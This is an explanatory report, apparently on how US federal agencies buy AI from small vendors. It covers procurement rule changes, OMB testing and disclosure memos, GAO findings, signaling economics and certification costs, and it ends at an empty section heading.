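# Safety Evidence from Small AI Vendors in Government Procurement

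## How governments buy AI, and which rules have loosened

Government agencies rely heavily on procurement, the purchase of goods and services from private suppliers, for artificial intelligence because companies make most of the technology. Industry produced nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024, according to Stanford University figures cited in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. US federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024.

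Some sellers are large AI companies. Others are small AI vendors, with few staff and little revenue, whose products usually run on an upstream model, meaning a general-purpose model made by another company. The small vendor adds instructions, a connection to the agency's records, perhaps some filters, and an interface for staff. It did not train the model and may know little more than the public about its training, which limits the safety evidence it can offer. Safety evidence here means anything that should change a buyer's estimate of how often, and how badly, a product will fail or cause harm in its intended use.

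### From a need to a contract

Most federal buying follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a government-wide rulebook that agencies extend with their own supplements. A purchase starts when a program office decides what it needs a product to do (the requirement) and looks at what the market offers. The contracting officer, who has legal authority to sign and change government contracts, then issues a solicitation describing what the agency wants and how it will compare offers. Companies bid, and the agency evaluates the bids, may negotiate over price, and awards one or more contracts. Agency staff then oversee the contractor's work and eventually close out the contract.

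An agency that wants test results, or the right to run its own tests later, has to ask before it signs a contract, because a vendor owes only what the contract contains. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency learned this with Maven, a system that analyzes imagery to identify potential targets for people to assess. The Defense Department first funded Maven without well-defined requirements to get the capability quickly. Officials told GAO that they then could not hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables, and they are now adding performance metrics before they award follow-on contracts.

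The full FAR process is slow. Senior leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) told GAO that a contract can take two years to award, and that approvals alone can take up to a year. Agencies therefore use shortcuts. They can use simpler procedures to buy a commercial product, which is roughly one that a company already sells or offers to the public. They can also order from schedules, which are catalogs of products from preapproved vendors at established prices. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buying office, manages these schedules, which cover AI as well as goods such as office furniture and medical equipment. Some agencies can also use an other transaction agreement, a binding agreement that the FAR does not govern and that the Defense Department often uses for prototypes.

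Buying AI through an existing contract can limit an agency's power to require testing. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help local communities write plans for reducing damage from natural disasters. A new contract would have come too late for its deadlines, so officials added the work to an existing one. That contract limited the AI terms they could add, so they could not require the vendor to test after award. The Department of Homeland Security had retired the tool by February 2026. GAO does not link the retirement to the missing tests, so the case is evidence only of lost contract rights.

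### Security, performance and safe behavior

Suppose a company of twelve people sells a tool that summarizes disability claims for government examiners, and the tool runs on another developer's model. A careful buyer needs to answer three questions about the tool, and answering one barely helps answer the others.

A secure AI system keeps outsiders from reading claimants' medical files or taking over the system. Agencies check for this through security authorization, an official approval that a service protects data and systems well enough for government use. FedRAMP 20x is a faster route to such approval for cloud services. The officials who grant authorization don't have to judge what the AI writes.

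To judge whether the tool works, the buyer wants to know whether its summaries are accurate and complete on ordinary claims, and whether examiners get through their caseload faster with them. A demonstration helps a little, but a test on the agency's own past cases helps much more.

Whether a tool behaves safely depends as much on its use as on the tool itself. A tool that summarizes 97 out of 100 claims correctly could still be a bad purchase if the other three summaries all omit evidence that favored the claimant, or if a sentence buried in an uploaded document can change the summary. An office that uses the summaries only to find old files can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable where an examiner denies benefits based on them, so neither the vendor nor the maker of the upstream model can certify a product in advance as safe for every buyer.

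### The rewrite of the rulebook

The government justifies looser procurement procedures on grounds of speed. In a White House (2025) release, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, attributed a widening gap in AI adoption largely to "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes." On April 15, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14275, which directed that the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) keep only provisions that are required by statute or otherwise needed for simplicity, effective procurement, or economic and national security.

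Officials have carried out the rewrite in an unusual order, with agencies adopting new text before formal rulemaking. The FAR Council, which oversees the regulation, issued replacement text for each part, and agencies adopted it through "deviations," formal departures from the codified rule. By April 2026, most agencies no longer observed the codified provisions, according to GAO. GSA set out to overhaul its own supplement the same way, with deviations through fiscal year 2026. The Council then turned to formal rulemaking, with public notice and comment. In June 2026 it proposed rules for twenty parts of the FAR, with comments due about July 23. Until final rules replace the old text, a small vendor that looks up the regulation in the official code may be reading rules its customer no longer follows.

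The "Revolutionary FAR Overhaul" has changed less than its name suggests. The law firm Schwabe, which reviewed the proposals with Alaska Native corporations and other small contractors in mind, judged most of the rewrite to be plain-language reorganization that leaves the underlying requirements alone. Some of the substantive changes would reduce a small firm's paperwork. For instance, the Council would cut back the representations that every bidder updates each year in the government's vendor database. Other changes are less favorable, such as giving contractors 90 days instead of a year to submit a settlement proposal after the government ends a contract for convenience.

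Two of the proposed changes would more directly affect who can sell AI to the government. The first would require contracting officers to look first for commercial products on existing government-wide contracts, such as the GSA schedules, then for commercial products elsewhere, and last for custom work. The second would make any section of the FAR that no statute requires expire after four years unless the Council renewed it. Schwabe points out that this would expose part of the "Rule of Two," under which a contracting officer must reserve a purchase for small businesses when at least two responsible ones are likely to bid at fair market prices. A statute requires this only up to a certain contract size. Above that size, the rule remains because the Council chose to keep it, and under the proposal the Council would have to keep renewing it.

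The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for agencies, is also pushing them toward commercial products. According to GovWin's *OMB Pressures Agencies Away from Custom Solutions Toward Commercial Offerings* (2026), OMB is increasing its scrutiny of agencies that choose custom contracts and has issued a new memo on the subject, M-26-12.

These changes help small vendors that have a finished product and a place on a schedule, but their effect on what buyers know about the product is more mixed. Writing a custom solicitation gives an agency more occasion to consider what could go wrong and put tests into the contract than ordering from a catalog does. GAO describes a similar tradeoff. Agencies that take up what vendors offer can get upgraded capabilities sooner, but if they leave out AI-specific terms, they run a higher risk of unexpected costs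 and of "model drift," the decline of a model's reliability over time.

### Central buying through OneGov

GSA launched its OneGov strategy in April 2025, shortly after a presidential order to consolidate procurement at GSA. Under the strategy, GSA aims to negotiate once for the whole government, instead of each agency bargaining for itself. By August 2025, GSA had reported agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A year later, the reported savings had passed $1.6 billion and GSA had agreed to extend some of the deals (Robles, 2026, *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI*). Those savings cover all of OneGov, including ordinary software. In September 2026, GSA and OpenAI reached a 27-month agreement at a discount, with charges based on use (Jamison, 2026, *GSA, OpenAI Reach OneGov Deal for Discounted ChatGPT Access*).

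*(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026) reported the contract on October 23, 2026, eighteen months after OneGov launched. The Maryland firm (US)AI will offer agencies discounts on software licenses and pilots until September 30, 2028. The contract shows that a small vendor can sell directly through OneGov, but one contract is far too little evidence that small vendors can do so routinely. Some reach agencies indirectly, through resellers.

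GSA also runs a similarly named platform, USAi, where agencies can try chat models from several companies. GSA officials told GAO that they run performance tests on the leading models and track the results over time. Shared testing could save a small vendor some money, since someone else has already tested the model its product is built on. But it would not cover the vendor's own instructions, data connections and filters, where many of the failures specific to the product will start.

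A OneGov agreement sets what an agency pays and how it gets access, but the agency must still assess under separate rules whether the product suits a given use.

### What agencies must still find out

Three OMB memos contain most of those rules. They bind agencies and affect vendors through the contracts agencies write. None covers national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to apply the latest one to them where practicable.

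The heaviest duties come from M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). They apply to high-impact uses, in which AI output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Decisions about benefits, credit, housing, employment and medical care can all qualify. A use remains high-impact even if a person reviews the output. M-25-22, the procurement memo issued the same day, paraphrases the definition as "the primary basis," a narrower test, so a buyer who reads only that memo could miss some uses. The wider wording should govern because M-25-22 defers to M-25-21 for the meaning of the term.

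For a high-impact use, the agency must follow seven minimum practices. It must test the AI before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes, and it must complete an impact assessment. After deployment, it must monitor the system, train its operators, and keep suitable human oversight. It must give people harmed by a decision access to timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal. Where appropriate, it must also give users and the public a way to provide feedback. Agencies had to document their compliance by April 3, 2026. If an agency cannot comply for a particular use, it must stop using the AI for that use.

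The agency needs information from the vendor to complete the impact assessment. Officials have to record the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, possible effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who didn't work on the system's development then reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. The entry on data requires a summary of the data used in design, training and testing. A small vendor can describe the data it added, but it can usually only pass on what the upstream model's developer has published about that model's training data.

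OMB foresaw part of this difficulty. An agency without access to a product's code, model or data must test it in other ways, such as querying the system and examining the answers, or giving the vendor evaluation data and getting results back. But a vendor that holds the test cases can tune its product to them.

The memo also lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a practice after finding in writing that the practice would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them, though the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. A small vendor's first sale is often a pilot, so its product may reach members of the public before anyone has to complete an impact assessment.

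OMB's memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers the purchase itself. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued since September 30, 2025, and to renewals since that date, whether or not the use is high-impact. Agencies evaluating proposals "must, to the greatest extent practicable, test proposed solutions," which leaves them a lot of room to decide that testing isn't practicable. GAO, the government's auditor, lists pre-award testing in its table of OMB's guidance among the actions agencies are only "encouraged" to take. The memo's text is stronger than that, but a contracting officer in a hurry can read it the same way GAO did.

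The required contract terms are firmer. The agency must be able to monitor and evaluate the system regularly, and OMB suggests doing so every quarter or twice a year. For its independent evaluations, the agency must use data it defines itself. That data should resemble the data in actual use, and the vendor should not have access to it. This is better practice than giving the vendor the test cases, which M-25-21 allows. The vendor must give the agency the access and time to run its tests, and the contract must describe how the vendor tests its own product. Contracts must also permanently bar the vendor from training commercially available AI on the agency's non-public data without explicit consent. For updates, OMB only encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before deployment, and to consider asking for notice of new features. Before any deployment, the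 system also needs its security authorization, which OMB treats as separate from testing and monitoring.

OMB's M-25-22 excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor. This exclusion matters now that agencies are supposed to buy commercial products first. Agencies consider whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial purposes apart from AI. A general software package with an added chatbot might therefore be excluded, but a product that is entirely AI rarely will be. GSA has bought similar software, a maintenance-tracking package whose vendor offered a chatbot that GSA had not asked for.

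The newest memo, M-26-04, is OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It implements an executive order against what the administration calls "woke AI," and its subject is whether large language models are truthful and ideologically neutral. Safety in the wider sense is not its purpose. It matters here because it contains the nearest thing to a standard federal list of vendor documents. In every solicitation for a language model, including one inside a larger product, an agency must request four items:

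- an acceptable use policy, which separates appropriate from inappropriate uses;
- a model card, system card or data card, meaning a short document on such things as training, known risks and test scores;
- resources for end users, such as tutorials or developer guides;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the two principles, for which a general inbox will do.

A small vendor can meet this list with little work. The original developer typically writes the acceptable use policy, as OMB notes, and also supplies the cards. The vendor can forward both, add a user guide and an email address, and satisfy the minimum without disclosing how its own changes affect the model's behavior. The memo puts those changes on a second, optional list. An agency that decides it needs more may ask a vendor that did not develop the model to disclose the controls it has added, such as system prompts,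 fine-tuning and filters. It may also ask for evaluation results and details of red teaming. For a product built on an upstream model, the optional list covers what the small vendor knows best and the buyer most needs. It would make more sense to put the vendor's own modifications on the minimum list.

OMB acknowledges that resellers and integrators will often know less than the developer and depend on its cooperation for what they can provide, and it tells agencies to take this into account. It also tells agencies to mark the requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate a contract when a vendor refuses to correct a violation. A small vendor could lose a contract over behavior that comes from a model it cannot retrain, unless it can correct the problem with its own instructions and filters.

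Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, also objects that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and puts little scrutiny on existing contracts. The text supports both points. The evaluation results on the optional list come from the vendor, and agencies need to amend older contracts only "to the extent practicable," or at the latest before they exercise an option to extend. The memo will expire on December 11, 2027, unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

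Compared with the rewritten FAR, though, these memos still require a good deal of agencies. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* describes the two April 2025 memos as continuing much of the Biden administration's approach, including its requirements for testing and impact assessment. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA has since added its own AI terms, which can be used in new contracts immediately. Procedure has loosened more than the duty to know what the agency is buying. Signing a contract takes fewer and simpler steps, but an agency that uses AI to help decide who gets benefits must still test it, assess its impact, and have an official sign for the risk.

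### Whether agencies can carry out the duty

A requirement to test AI does little good if an agency's staff don't know how. GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies (Defense, Homeland Security, GSA and VA) and analyzed 44 contracts and agreements behind them. It also interviewed officials at those agencies and the Commerce Department. All five agencies reported difficulties in each of the six areas GAO identified: access to technical experts, rights over data and intellectual property, slow acquisition methods, requirements and contract terms, testing, and cost.

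The sample is small, and GAO warns that it does not generalize. The agencies awarded those contracts between September 2018 and February 2025, before the president ordered the rewrite of the FAR, so the review cannot show the effects of the looser rules. It does show that agencies had trouble evaluating AI under the older, longer rules. VA officials working on a system for benefits claims struggled to set criteria for choosing among vendors because they lacked technical expertise. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement laboratory, said that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist. The guidance may be part of the problem. The Federation of American Scientists found that AI rules layered on top of the FAR can be hard for agencies and vendors to follow, particularly on when in a purchase to assess risk.

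Some teams found good methods on their own. Maven officials gave relatively small contracts to several vendors and tested their products before committing to anything larger, which gives a small firm a chance to prove itself at modest cost to both sides. But agencies had no reliable way to share such lessons. None of the four systematically collected them from its AI purchases, because no departmental policy required it. For example, FEMA staff noticed that a model for assessing disaster damage from aerial images had trouble telling types of dwelling apart, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but wrote none of this down. FEMA then kept the vendor on for another twelve months before retiring the system.

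That was better safety evidence than most vendors could supply, because it came from actual use. But the next FEMA office to consider the product would have had no record of it. GAO recommended that all four agencies require staff to collect such lessons and submit them to a repository that GSA manages. All four agreed, and Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026. Officials at every agency in the review said they had been left to work out for themselves how to buy AI, and buyers in that position will probably start from whatever the vendor sends.

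## Why a buyer would believe a vendor, and what proof costs a small firm

An agency that starts from whatever the vendor sends must decide how much of it to believe. Careful and careless vendors both describe their products as safe, in much the same words. Economists studied this problem in the 1970s, using the examples of used cars and job applicants. Their results help explain why a safe product can fail to find a buyer, and why making vendors spend more on proof doesn't always help.

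### Hidden quality

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, asked what happens to a market when sellers know how good their goods are and buyers can't tell. ("Lemon" is American slang for a bad car.) In his example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car has a price that would suit both sides. But because buyers can't tell the cars apart, they all have to sell at the same price.

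Suppose the price is 1. Owners of cars with quality above 1 keep them. The cars left on sale have an average quality of 0.5, so a buyer values one at 0.75 and won't pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, owners withdraw the best of the remaining cars, the average quality falls to 0.375, and a car is worth only about 0.56 to a buyer. At any price, the cars on sale are worth less to buyers than the price, so in the end nobody sells a car.

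Government markets don't collapse this neatly, but they face similar pressure. An agency that can't distinguish a well-tested tool for summarizing disability claims from a badly tested one has no reason to pay extra for the testing. The vendor that did the testing has higher costs and gets the same price, so it will be tempted to test less or sell elsewhere. Akerlof counted this loss of honest trade as part of the cost of dishonesty, in addition to the cheated buyer's loss.

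Akerlof assumes that sellers know the quality of their cars, but a small AI vendor that builds on an upstream model may have little idea how often its own product fails. Akerlof also considered the case where buyers and sellers share the same estimate of each car's quality, and found that trade resumes at a price based on expected quality. The agency would still end up with a product whose failure rate nobody knows. An honest declaration from a vendor that never checked doesn't solve this, so someone also has to find out how the product behaves.

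Akerlof listed several institutions that reduce the problem, including guarantees, brand names, and licensing, such as that required of doctors and lawyers. A brand works because customers who feel cheated can stop buying the company's products, including its other lines. This favors large suppliers, because a company with thousands of customers has a lot to lose from one scandal. A twelve-person firm making its first federal sale has no reputation to lose, and its guarantee is worth only what the firm can afford to pay. Akerlof warned that such institutions can also concentrate power. In procurement, an agency that relies on reputation will tend to keep buying from firms that already have one.

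### Signals that only a good seller can afford

A seller without a reputation can try to prove quality by spending money on something the buyer can see. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when this succeeds. The model has two kinds of workers, with productivity 1 and 2, and an employer who can't tell them apart. Education doesn't raise productivity in the model, but an amount *y* of it costs the more productive workers *y*/2 and the others *y*.

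Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a threshold amount of education and 1 to everyone else. Reaching the threshold raises a worker's pay by 1. The less productive workers will get that much education only if the threshold is below 1, and the more productive ones will as long as it is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups.

The model is useful for procurement mostly because it shows how a signal can fail. Raising the education threshold from 1.1 to 1.9 sorts the workers no better and costs the good ones more. If education costs both groups the same, it can't separate them, yet employers may keep demanding it and everyone may keep getting it, because anyone who stops will earn less. Spence described such requirements as stable prerequisites that convey no information. A signal can also fail because it comes only in large units. If workers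 can buy either one unit of education or three, one is too little to set the good workers apart, and three cost them more than the raise.

An agency can apply the same test to any document or certificate it might require, by asking whether a vendor with an unsafe product would find it harder to produce than a vendor with a safe one. The price of a document or certificate is a poor indicator of this difference.

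In practice a vendor's claim is credible if at least one of four conditions holds:

- the buyer can check it, for instance by running the product on cases the vendor has never seen;
- an independent party has checked it, as in a third-party audit;
- lying brings punishment, as it can under the False Claims Act, which makes contractors liable for knowingly false claims for payment;
- a bad product could not easily have produced the evidence.

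The GovAI Coalition's FactSheet is a 23-question disclosure form for vendors selling to state and local governments. A completed FactSheet doesn't meet any of these conditions by itself, but it can meet the third if the contract makes the answers binding. Even then, the threat of punishment is less effective against a firm with few assets, which may close instead.

### How far the evidence should move a buyer

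Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much these differences matter. In an illustrative example, 100 products are offered for the same use and 60 are safe enough for it. Before seeing any evidence, a buyer should give each product a 0.6 chance of being safe enough.

Now the buyer asks each vendor to write a safety document. Vendors supply a satisfactory one for 90 percent of safe products and 80 percent of unsafe ones, since writing it takes little more than a good template. That yields satisfactory documents for 54 of the 60 safe products and 32 of the 40 unsafe ones. A product with a satisfactory document therefore has a 54 in 86 chance of being safe, or about 0.63, barely above the 0.60 chance before the buyer read any documents.

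Suppose the buyer instead uses a held-back test set, which it keeps from the vendors so that they can't tune their products to it. If 90 percent of safe products and 20 percent of unsafe ones pass, then 54 safe products and 8 unsafe ones pass. The probability that a passing product is safe is 54/62, or about 0.87.

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. The buyer multiplies the odds before the evidence by the ratio between how often safe and unsafe products produce it:

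odds after = odds before × (rate among safe products ÷ rate among unsafe products)

The starting odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The document multiplies them by 0.9/0.8, which is about 1.1, and the test multiplies them by 0.9/0.2, which is 4.5.

| Illustrative evidence | Safe products that produce it | Unsafe products that produce it | Chance of safety with it | Chance of safety without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
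| Self-written document | 90% | 80% | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Pass on a held-back test | 90% | 20% | 0.87 | 0.16 |

If the document and the test result are independent, adding the document to the test result raises the figure only from 0.87 to 0.88. An agency that already has a good test therefore gains little assurance from the document, though it may need the document for other reasons.

The test's value also depends on keeping the cases secret. If they leak and vendors can tune their products until 80 percent of the unsafe products pass, a pass is no stronger evidence than the document. An agency that gives its test cases to the vendor, as OMB sometimes permits, may think the second row of the table describes its situation when the first row does.

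Even the good test leaves roughly one unsafe product in every eight that pass, which is too many for a high-impact use.

Agencies also differ in how well they can test. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2017) extends Spence's model to buyers with some direct but imperfect information, some better informed than others. An agency with its own evaluators can rely less on costly signals than one that has only the vendor's file.

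### When proof sorts firms by size

Proof usually has a large fixed cost, which a vendor pays once regardless of how much it sells. In another illustrative case, a certificate costs $60,000, a typical contract earns $30,000 (a 20 percent margin on $150,000), and a vendor wins one bid in four. Each bid therefore earns an average of $7,500 before the cost of the certificate, so the vendor needs eight bids to recover that cost. The certificate costs $600 per bid for a company that makes 100 bids, but $20,000 per bid for a company that makes three, which should expect to lose money.

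Averages make the small firm's position look better than it is. The firm has to win two contracts to recover $60,000. If each bid has an independent one-in-four chance, eight bids will win two contracts on average, but the firm still has about a 37 percent chance of winning fewer. That risk is more serious for a small firm, which may have borrowed the money, than for a large company that can absorb the loss.

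This arithmetic doesn't depend on whether the product is safe. If the $60,000 pays for a test that unsafe products nearly always fail, a pass is good evidence about the firms that took it, but the buyer can infer less about vendors without a certificate. Such a vendor might have an unsafe product, or might bid too seldom to justify the expense, so a buyer who rejects all of them is selecting partly for size.

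The calculation also assumes that one certificate is valid for every bid. That is reasonable for a building or a locked-down network, but less so for an AI product, because a material change, such as a new version of the upstream model, can make earlier test results unreliable. If the vendor has to repeat the work each year, it needs those eight bids every year.

### What one certificate costs

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a security program for defense contractors, illustrates these costs. It doesn't examine how an AI product behaves, but several organizations have estimated its cost, and their estimates differ by a factor of nearly six.

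Contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information have had to meet federal security standards since 2017, but for eight years the Pentagon mostly accepted their own reports that they did. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors in 2022 and found all ten in violation. The sample is small, but it suggests that firms with poor security could still report that they complied. The Department of Defense's final rule, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), set out to verify that contractors had put the required measures in place. Level 1 covers basic precautions, while Level 2 covers more sensitive information and requires either a self-assessment or, for many contracts, an assessment by an accredited outside organization.

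DefenseScoop reported the Pentagon's cost estimates from the proposed version of the rule, and CSIS estimates the cost of an outside assessment. Summit 7, which sells compliance services, gives a market price in *CMMC Phase 2 Suspended with 60 Day Review. What Happens Next?* The Small Business Administration, the federal agency that represents small firms, published much larger totals in a news release on July 13, 2026 (SBA, 2026).

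| Source | What the figure covers | Cost to a small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, in DefenseScoop | Level 1 self-assessment | Nearly $6,000 |
| Pentagon, in DefenseScoop | Level 2 self-assessment | Over $37,000 |
| Summit 7 | The outside assessment alone | $20,000–$50,000 every three years |
| Pentagon, in CSIS | First Level 2 outside assessment, with preparation | About $102,000, including about $31,000 for the assessor |
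| SBA | Total compliance, self-assessed | About $388,600 |
| SBA | Total compliance, assessed by an outside organization | Up to about $593,800 |

Even the cheapest item costs small firms more than larger ones. The Pentagon expected a Level 1 self-assessment to cost a small firm about $6,000 and a larger company about $4,000.

Most of the gap between the Pentagon and SBA comes from what each counted. The Pentagon left out the cost of meeting the security standards, on the grounds that contractors should have met them years ago. SBA estimated total costs, which can include new systems, encryption and security staff. The accounting firm PKF O'Connor Davies calls SBA's data inaccurate and cites the Pentagon's estimate of about $104,670 for a small firm's certification over three years. Summit 7 makes the more useful criticism, that SBA counted the cost of being secure as part of the cost of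 proving it. Counting differences may not explain the whole gap, though. SBA's totals for two kinds of firm are about $205,000 apart, twice the Pentagon's figure for an outside assessment, although the firms may also differ in other ways.

Spence's model gives a reason to separate the cost of fixing security from the cost of proving it. A firm with bad security has much more to fix before an assessment than a firm with good security, and that difference makes the certificate worth something to a buyer. Secure and insecure firms alike must pay for the assessor and the paperwork, and these costs weigh most on firms with few contracts to spread them over. A government that wants to help small vendors should therefore cut the cost of proof and leave the cost of fixing security mostly alone. The distinction is imperfect, since a separate secure network probably costs a ten-person firm nearly as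 much as a fifty-person one.

On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended the phase of the program that would have made outside assessments a condition of many contracts from November 10. Its reasons included the price of assessments and a shortage of assessors. More than 120,000 small firms would have needed to comply, according to the SBA, and only about 100 organizations were approved to do the assessments. For now the Pentagon relies on self-assessments and some government checks.

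The reaction doesn't show what small firms most need relief from. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that over half of more than 1,100 responses to a Pentagon inquiry supported the pause. Beal's *CMMC's Path Forward* (2026) relays reporting on the Pentagon's internal summaries of 997 responses. Respondents often complained of software licenses, specialized systems, documentation, and uncertainty over which information they had to protect. Some also named the cost of outside assessments. Licenses and specialized systems are largely costs of being secure, which the pause leaves in place. The law firm PilieroMazza, which took part in SBA's talks on behalf of small contractors, writes in *SBA Commends DoW CMMC Suspension* that it had favored more limited relief. A Pentagon task force has since suggested some limited measures, such as giving credit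 for overlapping work under other security frameworks and restarting the outside assessments on a narrower basis, but Beal notes that none has been approved.

These prices don't carry over to other schemes. FedRAMP and the European Union's AI Act, which sets duties for sellers of high-risk AI, require different work, and an audit of how an AI product behaves would too. With any scheme, it is still necessary to ask whether a quoted price covers making the product safe, showing that it is safe, or both.

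### Proof that money can't buy

A small vendor can't get some evidence however much it spends, because another company holds it. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association of federal contractors of all sizes, raises this problem in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). The draft contract clause covers language models that process government data. Among other things, it would require a contractor to certify, within 30 days of award, whether the model's configuration is meant to comply with foreign laws or policies. The Coalition objects that model providers typically don't share this information with their customers, and that a contractor who only builds on the model can't compel them to.

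Its members have an obvious interest in lighter duties, but Akerlof's argument suggests that the government should worry too. A scrupulous vendor will hesitate to sign a statement it cannot check, while a reckless one will sign at once. The requirement could therefore drive away the scrupulous vendors, which an agency would most like to keep.

The Coalition proposes a safe harbor that would shield contractors from liability for failures that result from a model provider's refusal to cooperate. This would protect honest vendors but leave the agency with the risk and no more information than before. A better rule would let vendors answer "unknown" without penalty for the answer itself, and let the agency decide whether the missing information is acceptable for that particular use.

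### How many small firms sell AI to the government

*Federal AI Spending in 2026* (Dawson, Denford and Desouza) puts the money that agencies had committed to AI contracts at $7.2 billion in 2026, up from $675 million in 2024. Small firms in some categories have won few of these contracts. Of 1,743 contracts, agencies set aside 12 for small businesses owned by service-disabled veterans, and one went to a woman-owned small business, each less than 1 percent of the total.

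These counts don't give small firms' overall market share, because they cover only two categories of owner and the 12 set-asides leave out anything that veteran-owned firms won in open competition. In the same data, 87 percent of vendors hold only one or two contracts. Dawson and colleagues take this as a sign that the market is open to newcomers. They may be right, but a vendor with one federal AI contract can still be a very large company. The figure also means that most vendors have very few federal AI contracts over which to spread the cost of proof.

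The reasons for low participation are less clear than officials suggest. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said that costs, a shortage of assessors and complex timelines were "actively forcing innovative new entrants and small businesses to opt out" of defense contracts, MeriTalk reported. SBA says that CMMC's burdens caused many firms to leave defense work or consider leaving. Both agencies were defending the suspension at the time. Neither statement includes a count of firms that left, and both are about defense contractors in general, not AI vendors. Dawson and colleagues leave open whether policy changes or structural barriers explain the low numbers in their data.

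Defense rules could still matter a great deal, because the Defense Department accounts for 1,319 of the 1,743 AI contracts and almost 99 percent of their potential value. But BDO's *Defense Contractors Face a New Reality* notes that CMMC exempts contracts exclusively for commercial off-the-shelf items, so a vendor selling an unmodified product may be exempt, while one that adapts the product to an agency's needs may not be.

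According to CSIS, compliance costs could keep newcomers out even if nobody intended it. A company seeking its first defense award may have to pay for new systems, training and an assessment before it can compete, while incumbents already have compliant networks. Large contractors have made the problem worse by demanding Level 2 from small subcontractors whose work doesn't currently involve sensitive information, in case it does later.

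### Should firms that can't afford proof stay out?

One objection to sympathy for small vendors is that a firm unable to prove its product safe should not sell it to the government. Much of this objection is right. CSIS points out that stolen weapons data does just as much damage when it is taken from a small company. Likewise, wrongly losing disability benefits hurts a claimant just as much when the vendor has twelve employees. A vendor that can't afford to fix a known defect, or to keep claimants' files secure, should lose the sale.

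The cost of proof depends heavily on what the buyer asks for and who pays first, so the reply is wrong to treat it as a fact about the vendor. Suppose, again for illustration, that an agency spends $60,000 to build a held-back test set and ten vendors take the test. The cost comes to $6,000 per vendor, and no vendor has to risk $60,000 before its first sale. The agency also gets results it can compare. But someone at the agency has to know how to build the test, and officials at several agencies have told federal auditors that they struggle to find technical experts.

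CSIS notes that contractors on fixed-price contracts have to build the expected cost of certification into their bids, so the public already pays for much of the winners' proof. If the government paid for certification directly, it would partly be replacing money it already gives vendors. CSIS suggests ten-year federal loans for the upfront expense, with forgiveness tied to performance. Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already offer grants that can cover CMMC costs. Such schemes remove some of large firms' advantage without lowering the standard, but they would waste money if unsafe vendors could get the certificate as easily as safe ones.

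Excluding small firms also deprives an agency of information, a loss that never appears in its accounts. Spence observed that an employer whose beliefs drive a group of workers out of the market receives no evidence that could correct those beliefs. Similarly, an agency that buys only from firms able to afford an expensive certificate will never find out whether the others were unsafe.

Being unable to pay for one particular certificate is a weak reason to reject a vendor, provided the agency has other evidence that would be hard to produce for an unsafe product. If the use is high-impact and neither the vendor nor the agency can pay for evidence of that quality, the agency shouldn't buy the product for that use.

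## Fast-track security approval

Much of the security authorization for cloud-based AI products goes through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which lets agencies share one security review instead of each starting from scratch. Its faster route, FedRAMP 20x, began as a pilot in 2025 and opened to cloud providers generally in the summer of 2026. A small AI vendor may have this approval and little other safety evidence, so a buyer needs to know what the approval covers.

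### The older route

Under the older route, called Rev5, a vendor writes a plan explaining how it meets each item in a federal catalog of security controls. An independent assessor audits the vendor against the plan, and a sponsor, an agency that wants the product, authorizes it. *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025), a field report by an engineer who led several 20x submissions, says a typical plan runs 800 to 1,000 pages or more. Assessments are annual, so the plan can stop matching the running system between them. By mid-2024 the program had authorized fewer than 350 services in ten years, according to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*.

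The sponsor requirement was especially awkward for newcomers. A firm with no federal customers had to find an agency willing to take it through the process before other agencies could easily buy from it.

This paperwork didn't guarantee a sound decision, either. Dudley and Burke (2026) reported in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* that federal reviewers complained in 2024 that Microsoft had not properly documented the security of a major cloud product. The reviewers couldn't vouch for it, but FedRAMP approved it anyway. A twelve-person firm would probably not get the same leniency.

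### Proof by indicator

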